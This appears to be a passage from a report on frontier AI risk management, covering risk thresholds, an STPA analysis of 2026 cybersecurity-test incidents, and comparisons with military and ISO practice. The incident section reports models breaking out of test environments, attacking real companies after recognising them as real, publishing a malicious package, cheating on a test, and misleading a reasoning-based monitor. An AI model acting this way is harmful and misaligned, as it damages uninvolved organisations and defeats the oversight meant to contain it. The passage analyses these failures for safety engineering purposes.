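Because the estimates are weak, it is unclear whether companies should base decisions on them. A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

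Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because harm is what people care about. But estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for release decisions. They recommend that companies set a limit on risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds.

To see how this would work, suppose a government decides that a model may add at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts estimate the added risk for models with different scores on a test:

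| Test score | Best estimate of added risk per year | Cautious estimate, ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 40% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |

On the best estimates, the capability threshold belongs somewhere between 40% and 60%. On the cautious estimates, it belongs between 20% and 40%. Once the company has chosen a threshold, its staff can check a score, which is much easier than estimating a risk again for every model. The table also shows how strong the safeguards must be. If a model scores 60% and the company uses the cautious estimate, they have to prevent at least 95% of the added risk:

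1 − (1/10,000 ÷ 1/500) = 0.95

Several good arguments support making estimates even when they are poor. A company that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it estimates it. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder to rationalize a model's risk as acceptable once the model is ready. Murray and colleagues argue that a company that never measures risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are sufficient. They also think published numbers help experts find exactly where they disagree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that figures allow governments to compare AI with other dangers.

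There is also a strong case for refusing to give a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes modelling of these risks as still at an early stage and the limits of expert judgement as underexplored. Koessler and colleagues concede that a limit on risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, as the troop carrier's program manager had. A false number can also do more damage than admitting ignorance, because officials may stop looking for a danger if they believe its probability is one in a million.

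A capability threshold does not remove these problems, because someone still has to decide where to set it, but it can remain useful even if an estimate is wrong. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose that stronger safeguards begin when a model can complete the 32-step simulated attack at all. They chose that point because no model had done so before 2026, and they would keep it even if their dollar figures proved wrong.

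The best use of estimates differs between the three hazards. For cyberattacks, companies could set limits on expected losses now and correct them each year as new crime figures arrive. For biological attacks, a company should use the cautious end of the range to choose its capability thresholds, and should not treat the middle as a forecast. For sabotage, a low estimate should not by itself justify giving a model more access. The company can limit what the model can change without approval, and it can check those limits without knowing how likely the model is to have a hidden aim.

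## The 2026 test incidents analysed as system accidents

When a company relies on limiting what a model can reach, someone has to check that the limit is in place. In 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In at least five cases, a model did not have to escape, because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

### What happened

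OpenAI made the first disclosure, on 21 July. Several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident from January that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

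In all four incidents, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, built the tests. Anthropic incorrectly told the model in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access.

| Model | What it did | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Few details published; in Anthropic's preliminary view, no worse than the others | Not published |
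| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, in four separate runs | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | The model carried on in all four runs after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, a public store of Python software | 15 outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
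| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access to that company's systems | The model stopped when it recognised that the target was real |

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had also hacked a company during a test. A spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Irregular also said the model had not broken out of a sealed environment or done anything technically sophisticated.

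The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of case on 4 August. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### How STPA works

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Navy pilot who tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead in a planned test. The software on the pilot's aircraft could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. Nothing had broken, but apparently nobody involved in the test knew that the software could do this.

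STPA treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, gives commands and receives feedback about their effects. It chooses commands using its picture of the situation, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. When that picture is wrong, a sensible command can be dangerous. The analysis has four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses that people want to prevent, and the conditions of the system that would lead to them in the worst case.
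2. They draw who controls what, with the commands going down and the feedback coming up.
3. They ask when each command would be unsafe. It could be missing, given when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or kept up for the wrong length of time.
4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about, and how a safe command could fail to take effect.

Analysts list an unsafe command even if some other safeguard ought to catch it, because that safeguard may fail.

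### Who controlled what

For the 2026 tests, the main losses are the theft or destruction of outsiders' data and damage to their systems. The hazard is that a model with instructions to attack can reach systems whose owners have not agreed to take part. Two requirements follow from this hazard. The model must not be able to reach such systems, and if it does, someone must notice and stop it.

This description of the hazard applies however the model got out, whether through Anthropic's open connection, the flaw that OpenAI's models exploited or the access that the British testers gave on purpose.

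The next step is the map of control. The table applies it to Anthropic's incidents.

| Part | What it controls | Feedback or information it needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test staff | The model's instructions, and when a run starts and stops | Evidence that the environment was sealed, and an alarm if the model got out | A misunderstanding with Irregular hid the open connection, and nobody stepped in during the runs |
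| Irregular | How the test environment is set up | A check of every route to the internet | Neither company knew that a route was open |
| Test environment | What the model can reach | A signal when traffic leaves for the internet | Neither company reviewed the logs closely enough to notice |
| Model | The computers it gets into | A list of permitted targets, and accurate information about the network | The instructions contained no such list and said there was no internet access |
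| Outside owners | Their own systems | A warning, and a way to reach the testers | Two of the first three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them |

The map has no line from the outside owners back to the test staff. PyPI's automatic security systems removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but the staff didn't know about the removal, and the model went on to prepare another package.

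### Unsafe commands and their causes

Each of the four ways a command can be unsafe has an example in these tests.

| Problem | Unsafe command |
|---|---|
| Missing | Staff do not tell the model which systems are off limits when it can reach outside systems. |
| Given when it shouldn't be | Staff start an attack exercise while the environment has an open route to the internet. |
| Badly timed | Staff stop a run only after the model has entered an outside system. |
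| Wrong length | The model continues an attack after reaching a real company. |

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to describe the actual conditions at this step and leave mistaken beliefs for the fourth, so that the list allows for several causes. For example, staff might start an exercise with an open route because they misunderstood a supplier, someone changed a setting overnight, or the environment had a flaw nobody knew about.

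For Anthropic, the cause was a misunderstanding that no check corrected before the run. Asking both companies to communicate better would help a little, but testing the connection would help much more, because the test would work whatever either company believed.

The exercises were also flawed. Opus 4.7 and the internal research model could not reach their fictional targets, and then looked for alternatives on the internet. Checking that each exercise was solvable might have prevented both attacks, even with the internet connection open.

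The false statement about the internet partly explains why the models carried on, but Mythos 5 also misread accurate information. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of a real system in only about 1% of its actions. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but by September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

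That bias could also mislead a safeguard, because a monitor that relies on a model's account of its situation can repeat the model's mistake. Anthropic ran the records through a monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's claims that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

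Anthropic now thinks its choice between two versions of Mythos 5 was a mistake that probably also contributed to the model's behaviour. One version had been trained partly on exercises that rewarded it for giving up when a task was legitimately blocked. The company's alignment tests showed only a small difference between the two, and employees found the version without those exercises more usable, so the company chose that one. An analysis of the test environment alone would have missed this decision.

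The January incident is a reason to ask how a safe command could fail to take effect. Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task, so it apparently had no working way to end the exercise, and it then broke into outside systems. Anthropic has not yet studied this incident in depth, but a reliable stop command is easy to provide, and capability tests would probably not reveal that one was missing.

### The risk of the test itself

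Before a weapons programme runs a test, it has to assess the risk, and an official has to accept that risk. This risk, called event risk, applies to one version of the system, so the Department of Defense expects that a single system may need several risk acceptances. By the same logic, a company that put a new model into an old test environment would need a new assessment, because the configuration would have changed.

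The choice of event affects the rating. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review entered outside systems:

6/141,006 = 1/23,501

Suppose each intrusion costs its victim $200,000. The military standard classes that as a marginal loss, and the probability per run is level D. The risk code is therefore 3D, a medium risk that a program manager can accept alone. If the probability is instead assessed over the whole set of tests, intrusions are almost certain, which is level A. The code becomes 3A, a serious risk that a more senior official must accept, with the user representative's agreement.

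The whole set is the better choice because the runs were not independent. One firm had built all the exercises that went wrong, and a single mistake in its setup could affect many runs. Nobody had these figures in advance, so an assessor would have had to use the verbal probability levels. The assessor would also have had to rate severity by the harm a model could do by attacking strangers' computers, which is much worse than the harm these models did.

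Anthropic's July report does not name anyone who accepted the risk of the tests. Nobody could have knowingly accepted the open connection, because nobody knew about it. But someone could have considered whether a model without its usual safeguards should depend on a single containment barrier that nobody had checked. Anthropic made a decision about risk, even if nobody recorded it as one, when it left those safeguards off to measure the model's full abilities. It admits that doing so is safe only if the environment contains the model.

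The outside owners had nobody like the military's user representative to speak for them. Staff could not have asked every owner, since they could not know which of thousands of systems a model might find. But they could have identified one owner, because the fictional target in the Opus 4.7 test shared its name with an active website, and a search for the name would have led to the real company.

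Someone else would have had to represent the rest, such as a national cybersecurity agency or the operators of a shared service like PyPI, whose users were exposed together. Either could have asked for proof that the environment was sealed. Incident reporting laws do not serve this purpose, because they apply only after something has gone wrong.

### Did a capability threshold cover the hazard?

Anthropic's policy in July had no threshold for cyberattacks. Its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings came closest to applying because it depends partly on a model's access, but it concerns models that people rely on heavily.

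OpenAI has thresholds for cyber abilities, and its Critical level calls for safeguards during development. But a company learns whether a model has reached a threshold by testing it, so if safeguards begin only after the result, the test itself runs without them. A company can avoid this by assuming, until testing ends, that every new model has crossed the threshold.

A capability threshold fits OpenAI's incident, where the models needed unusual skill to get out, better than it fits Anthropic's. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques and found no complex flaws, and one was an early version of a model from January. The danger came from instructions to attack, an open connection and many hours without supervision. A much less capable model could have caused harm in the same conditions.

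### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused its cyber tests and admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. A security drive that began in April had tightened its own systems but missed tests, especially those run by outside firms. It has since resumed testing with new rules, which it also asks its partners to follow:

- Testers check before every test that the environment is sealed. By default it has no internet access.
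- The model first tries to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment.
- Testers confirm that each exercise is solvable.
- The instructions say what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the exercise if the model leaves the permitted scope.

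These rules address most of the gaps in the control map, but they do not mention any way for the model to end an exercise or for outside owners to reach the testers.

The military's order of preference ranks a sealed environment far above an instruction, which resembles the painted line beside the troop carrier's ramp. Anthropic's experiment supports this ranking. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder to stay within scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it came three steps earlier. The original run contained nearly 1,900 actions, so an instruction at the start would have been a weak safeguard on its own.

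When a test needs internet access, as in the British case, there is no isolation from the internet to check. Anthropic says it will work with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted scope.

Anthropic also added a deliberately misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests. In this simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. The results therefore show an improvement but give little idea of how often the newer models would attack a real company.

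Less is known about the other companies' changes. Meta promised a full account after its investigation, and Irregular said it was preparing a paper on running such tests securely. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta that called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. A common standard would be especially useful where several companies depend on the same supplier, as Anthropic and Meta did.

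### Hindsight, missing facts and cost

This analysis has the advantage of knowing how the tests ended. Dekker warns in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* that investigators nearly always know more than the people involved did. Before the attack, the fictional company with a real company's name was one detail among a great many exercises, though it now looks like an obvious warning. Leveson and Thomas recommend a method related to STPA, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), for accidents that have already happened. A fairer trial of STPA would apply it to a test that has not yet gone wrong and see whether it reveals anything the staff had missed.

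The public facts are also incomplete. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Anthropic is describing its own failed tests, and its view of the causes changed within six weeks. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to confidential information and staff. The agreement between Anthropic and Irregular might show who was responsible for checking the connection, which could change this analysis considerably.

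The usual objection to STPA is its cost. In response, Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. To the complaint that the method is subjective, Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best available guide where data are scarce. He does not claim that only STPA could find such problems. The main advantage of STPA over informal discussion is that others can check which commands the analysts considered.

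Frontier AI can change a lot in five months, and a full analysis of one model's uses could be out of date before it was finished. But testing arrangements change more slowly than models. Mylius points out that companies can reuse much of an analysis and begin with the losses that matter most. A company could map its test environments once, then recheck the parts that a new model, supplier or connection affects.

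## What each approach captures and what it misses

The table below compares the company frameworks, as a group, with the eight steps of the military standard. Many of the reasons in the table come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks. A step counts as present if most frameworks cover its main parts, partial if they cover some of them, and absent if they cover almost none.

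| Military step | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Present | The framework is the plan. Nine of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. |
| 2. Find hazards | Partial | Most companies choose two to four areas of severe risk in advance. Only Meta commits to looking for new ones after release. |
| 3. Rate them | Partial | Several companies define severe harm, but few rate how likely it is. |
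| 4. List possible safeguards | Partial | Most companies list safeguards, often as options. They rarely estimate how far each would reduce the risk. |
| 5. Choose and install safeguards | Partial | Some companies tie particular safeguards to each threshold, but without the military's order of preference. |
| 6. Check them | Partial | Several companies test their safeguards. None shows in advance that they are strong enough for the threshold. |
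| 7. Accept the risk | Partial | Many frameworks name the people who approve a release, but nobody who speaks for those exposed has to agree. |
| 8. Watch for changes | Partial | Some companies retest models on a schedule. Nine of the twelve scored 10% or less for looking for new risks after release. |

No step is entirely missing from the AI frameworks, but a company could follow a typical one closely without writing down how likely a harm is or which safeguards it rejected. The table compares documents, and practice may differ from them, since a weapons programme can neglect a step that its standard requires and an AI company can do more than it publishes.

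### Attackers, thieves and unknown uses

The military standard covers only unintentional harm, so engineers who use it leave theft and sabotage to security specialists. The Frontier Model Forum notes that risk management in industries such as aviation has a similar focus, while AI frameworks give more attention to misuse. Misuse may not involve a malfunction in the ordinary sense, as when a chatbot answers a question about how to make a nerve agent.

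Theft is also a different problem for an AI model than for most weapons, because a thief can copy the model's weights and leave the original in place, and nobody can recall the copy. The eight military steps don't address this, but a frontier AI risk framework can require tighter security as models become more dangerous.

The Department of Defense defines a system as something that performs a designated function within a stated environment. A troop carrier fits this definition, but a frontier model has no single function, and its customers choose the environment. A developer can check a model against a capability threshold before it knows who those customers will be.

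Frameworks also contain rules for abilities that no model yet has. Weapons engineers start early too, sometimes with little more than a drawing, but they can usually tell from it what the weapon will do. A developer that trains a larger model learns much of what the model can do by testing it. If the developer has already written a threshold, it doesn't have to invent its response just before a release, when delay costs the most.

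### Small hazards and the record of each one

The military's list of hazards has no minimum severity. It includes both a step that might twist a soldier's ankle and a ramp that might kill one. Engineers must also consider effects on the public and the environment. Most frontier frameworks would leave out a coding agent that deletes one customer's files, because the harm is too small.

Small hazards are worth listing because they hurt people and because a small accident can have the same cause as a large one. Anthropic's models did limited damage when someone left their test environments connected to the internet. A more capable model could have done much more harm through the same connection.

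Each entry in the military's tracking system records a hazard from its first rating to sign-off. A contract can require a fuller version that also names each hazard's cause and the person who has to act, and that includes hazards reported by subcontractors and suppliers. A shared entry on internet access in the test environments that Irregular built for Anthropic would have needed evidence that someone had checked the access.

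After a system enters service, the program office keeps its hazard list up to date. It must also help investigate serious accidents by supplying its hazard analyses and recommending improvements to the equipment, especially ones that reduce human error. Some AI companies also update their analysis after release, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. Meta may add new areas of risk to its framework, but its process starts only when a model can enable a threat scenario from beginning to end. Stelling and colleagues think this could miss dangerous abilities that fall short of that.

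### Which AI safeguards remove a hazard

The military prefers removing a hazard to guarding against it. The table below shows how the military's order of preference might apply to a chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon. The right-hand column shows what would happen to each safeguard if a thief copied the model.

| Order of preference | AI safeguard | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
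| 1. Remove the hazard | Leave material about such weapons out of the training data | It still helps, unless the thief teaches the model what is missing |
| 2. Change the design | Train the model to refuse dangerous requests | The thief can train the model to comply |
| 3. Add a protective device | Run filters that block dangerous questions and answers | The thief can run the model without them |
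| 4. Add a warning | Alert staff when a user seems to be planning an attack | Staff see nothing |
| 5. Rely on rules and training | Forbid such use in the terms of service | The thief ignores them |

Removing training data is the best of these measures if it works, but it is difficult and has drawbacks. Feakins and colleagues think developers cannot remove all the relevant material because there is too much data to search, so a model with most of it removed would not reach the military's "eliminated" level. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the biology useful for discovering drugs is close to the biology useful for making weapons. Removal would be even less practical for cyberattacks, since breaking into software draws on many of the same skills as writing it. A company that chooses a lower-ranked measure for these reasons should record them.

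Refusal training is hard to rank. It changes the model itself, which suggests the second rank, but the model still has the dangerous knowledge, and a clever prompt may bring it out. In that respect, refusal training is more like teaching soldiers to stay behind a painted line, which belongs in the fifth rank.

Feakins and colleagues give a simple example of how a developer might work through these choices. The developer cannot clean the training data completely, so it trains the model on people's judgements of the model's answers. Some harmful answers still get through, so it adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it replies. Someone then accepts the remaining risk and also a new one, because training on people's judgements can make a model flatter its users. The Department of Defense warns more generally that a safeguard that suits one discipline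 may create hazards in another.

A safety engineer might still object that both added safeguards are forms of training, so the same trick could defeat both. A filter outside the model would probably add more protection than a third round of training. Monitoring belongs lower in the order because it depends on someone responding in time. The Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), urged Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection.

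### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues assessed what the frameworks commit companies to do. They took their 65 criteria from an earlier proposal for managing AI risk that borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight, and each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". Two researchers scored the frameworks, two others checked the scores, and the team published its reasons for all 780.

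Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 51%, as the average of the four groups shows:

(47 + 28 + 54 + 75)/4 = 51

| Group | Median | Score with every best practice | One of the better practices |
|---|---|---|---|
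| Finding risks | 16% | 47% | xAI describes five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. |
| Analysing and judging risks | 17% | 28% | Google DeepMind ties its security levels to an outside scale and gives reasons for each. |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | Amazon names its encryption standards and verifies some security measures mathematically. |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | G42 commits to an outside audit every year. |

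Governance has by far the largest gap between the median and the best practices. Companies could copy audits and risk committees from banks or from one another, so their low scores probably reflect a lack of will more than a lack of knowledge. In risk analysis, by contrast, even the best practices combined score only 28%. Stelling and colleagues suggest the necessary methods may not exist yet, which fits how hard it is to estimate the probability of a biological attack or sabotage.

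Companies outside the five leading developers got the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria. NVIDIA, for instance, commits to regular safety drills, and Naver commits to testing its models every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. The leading companies may have something to learn from these commitments, but it may also be easier for a company to make ambitious promises when it is unlikely to have to carry them out.

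Three of the six authors also helped write the proposal from which the criteria come, so a low score partly reflects how far a framework is from their own idea of a good one. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The authors disclose this, and readers can check their reasons, but the ranking depends on what the scorer counts. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5% because it looked at more than the frameworks.

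A high score also doesn't show that a company is safe. A company could earn points for a threshold that is set too high to matter, or for a promise it later breaks. xAI committed to sharing test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

Close reading caught changes that a summary would miss. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example of substantially faster AI research. The September version refers only to "historical rates", which makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

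The scores cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The new version would probably gain points for its regular estimates of remaining risk and lose some for dropping the promise to pause. Separate grades from the summer of 2026 suggest little general improvement. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI a failing grade. Those grades cover the companies' wider conduct, so they don't update the percentages. But the institute also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits, two of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues had reported.

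### Comparison with international standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards and guides for managing risk in many industries. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), a University of Oxford memo, compares several of these with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The main ISO documents it uses are ISO 31000 on risk in general, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI, and Guide 51 on safety.

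The basic difference is that ISO standards describe how to search for risks without fixing the results in advance, whereas the companies mostly start with a list of risks. The standards also call for an organisation to state the limits of its knowledge, which the frameworks rarely do. Risk criteria in the standards are defined in terms of consequences and likelihood, while the companies' thresholds are only implicitly connected to either.

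Nobody can tell whether a given level in OpenAI's framework represents the same expected harm for different dangers. Suppose a model that just reaches High in biology would add 100 expected deaths a year, and one that just reaches High in cybersecurity would add two deaths a year. Both would be rated High, so readers couldn't tell the difference from the label.

AI companies could easily adopt some of the ISO rules. Guide 51 ranks ways to reduce risk, with safe design first, protective devices second and information for users third. It also calls for assessing risk before and after safeguards, which Microsoft already does. The medical device standard lets a manufacturer reuse the analysis of a similar product only after systematically checking how the differences could matter. An AI company that relies on tests of an earlier model could follow the same rule.

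The frameworks do better than the standards in some respects. Ziosi and colleagues found that general standards rarely call for outside testing and do not explicitly cover reporting channels for serious incidents, while some frameworks include both. The frameworks also use early signs of a dangerous ability to trigger deeper testing, which the standards seldom do. ISO reviews its standards every five years, but a frontier model can become obsolete much sooner. Three of the people who wrote the memo come from SaferAI, so its agreement with the scoring study is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected teams would be.

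### Safety cases as a bridge

Safety cases could connect the two approaches. A company would have to write one when its model reaches a capability threshold, and a hazard analysis would determine what the safety case has to cover. Test results would then serve as evidence for particular claims in the safety case instead of being the sole basis for judging whether the system is safe.

Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. By 2014 about three-quarters of British military aircraft had one in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the arguments and evidence for it. AI researchers generally use three kinds of argument in safety cases: that the model is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model would not try.

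Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. For example, they criticize a draft for supporting the claim "no risk of novel cyberattack" directly with evidence and no argument. A good score on a hacking test is not enough without reasons to think the test would have revealed the danger. A proper safety case would have to argue that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the testers used good tools, and that the model performed as well as it could.

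More broadly, Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases rest on tests just before release, whereas in aviation, firing birds into an engine is one check among many. A full case for an AI model would begin with the choice of training data and continue until the company retires the model. In their example, they take two dangers, weapons and deceptive models, and make separate arguments for development, deployment and the period afterwards.

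Some critics within AI safety doubt the value of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who sets out to show that a model is safe may stop investigating once the argument seems complete. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence from the start, but they acknowledge that a bad one becomes "paper safety", an exercise in approving a decision already made.

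A company with a release date to meet has a strong incentive to write a poor safety case, so the value of a safety case depends heavily on who reviews it. A safety case also can't find hazards by itself. Feakins and colleagues chose the two hazards in their example, and they leave open who should decide which hazards a real case must include.

### A few severe risks or a full list

The Frontier Model Forum gives the main argument for a short list of risks. Nuclear power, finance and national security all separate ordinary risks from those that need exceptional precautions. Britain's register of national risks, for example, reserves its catastrophic class for events that would kill more than 1,000 people or cost tens of billions of pounds. A company can correct a chatbot's rude answers after release but can't undo a pandemic, so other company policies can handle the ordinary risks.

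A short list of harms also keeps a company's promise to halt development credible, because the company could not halt every time it found a harm if the framework covered them all. The forum adds that governments broadly recognise the most extreme dangers, while views of other AI harms vary between cultures. This makes it easier to agree on common rules for the severe risks.

Researchers who worry most about extreme risks are among those who argue for a wider analysis. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that companies should estimate total risk, including threats nobody has thought of. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where avoiding the mines you can detect is only part of the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the paper as their personal views.

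Suppose a company knows of five threats, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and reduces each to 0.1%. If threats that nobody has listed add another 2%, the total falls from about 7% to about 2.5%:

5 × 0.1% + 2% = 2.5%

Most of the remaining risk now comes from threats that aren't on the list, so more work on the five known threats can hardly reduce it. A company that counted only those five would report a risk of 0.5%.

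Collman and colleagues found that Anthropic's March 2025 policy left out highly persuasive AI because Anthropic did not understand the danger well enough. Yet the same policy required a compelling case that no threat outside its evaluations posed a substantial risk. A poorly understood danger should still be included, with a wide estimate of its risk. Oil companies, by contrast, investigate accidents and near misses to identify and document previously unknown risks, which a manager must then either reduce or formally accept.

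Their criticism that no framework leads to probabilities is now partly out of date, since Anthropic has published odds for novel weapons. Their remedy is also less convincing than their criticism, because the 2% in the example is invented and a company would have little better basis for its own figure. They believe superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, and they expect honest estimates to show that the companies should stop. But a company could use the same method with a much smaller number for unknown threats and reach the opposite conclusion.

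System safety researchers have a different argument for a long list, one that doesn't depend on estimating the unknown. Feakins and colleagues ask when a badly specified goal becomes a hazard. If it counts as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, a developer may ignore it while its effects are small and easier to study. For example, a model that flatters its users may already be harming some of them psychologically.

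A framework can cover more harms without analysing them carefully. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise the risks of particular uses, not only catastrophes. Yet Cohere had the lowest score of the twelve.

A company could combine the two approaches by keeping the promise to halt for the few most severe risks and assigning a rating and a responsible person to every other hazard in the places it controls. The forum already accepts that frameworks should add new risks as understanding improves, and a record of small failures would help companies find them. For example, an open connection in a test environment would start with a low rating, which would rise as soon as someone tested a model that could do serious damage through it.

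## Who should accept the risk

Even when every hazard has been listed and fairly rated, someone must decide whether the remaining risks are worth taking. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes or shares that decision. Nobody outside the company has to agree, although most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no connection with the company.

### What a signature is for

Requiring an official to sign for a risk makes that person responsible for it, though the signature does not itself make the system safer. An official who knows that an investigator may one day read the file has good reason to ask awkward questions before signing. The requirement also sends larger risks to higher authority. Unlike the program manager for a troop carrier, a senior executive can compare the vehicle with other ways of moving troops and is in a position to cancel it. If the rules also require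 the agreement of the people exposed to the risk, they can object before others accept it for them.

The table compares the military chain with those of three AI companies, as their documents describe them.

| Organisation | Who answers for the decision? | Do larger risks go higher? | Can those exposed object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military | A named official | Yes, through three levels | Yes, for serious and high risks |
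| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Only if a marginal risk argument plays a major role | No |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate | No, though the board can reverse a decision | No |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | One or more of three councils | No | No |

The companies do best on responsibility, though OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra didn't name the person who accepted the risk.

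Everyone in the military chain who can sign also answers for delivering the weapon on time and within budget, a weakness the table doesn't show. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) requires independent technical risk assessments for major programmes, but for many of these the officials who approve the programme need only take the results "under advisement". Even the user representative may want the equipment badly, and a commander whose troops have no armoured carrier could reasonably agree to a dangerous ramp.

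### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

A similar weakness at NASA contributed to the deaths of seven astronauts on the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During launch in January, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February.

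The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) gave NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam strike in explaining the accident. Foam had struck earlier shuttles without disaster, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers worried about the wing had to prove it was unsafe, although the usual rule required proof that it was safe. NASA's safety staff were little help to them because they depended on the shuttle programme for funding and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. The board concluded that pressure over cost and schedule could therefore influence safety decisions without anyone intending it.

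The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and would be the only body that could waive them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A manager who wanted to fly with a substandard part would have to persuade someone who gained nothing from an early launch.

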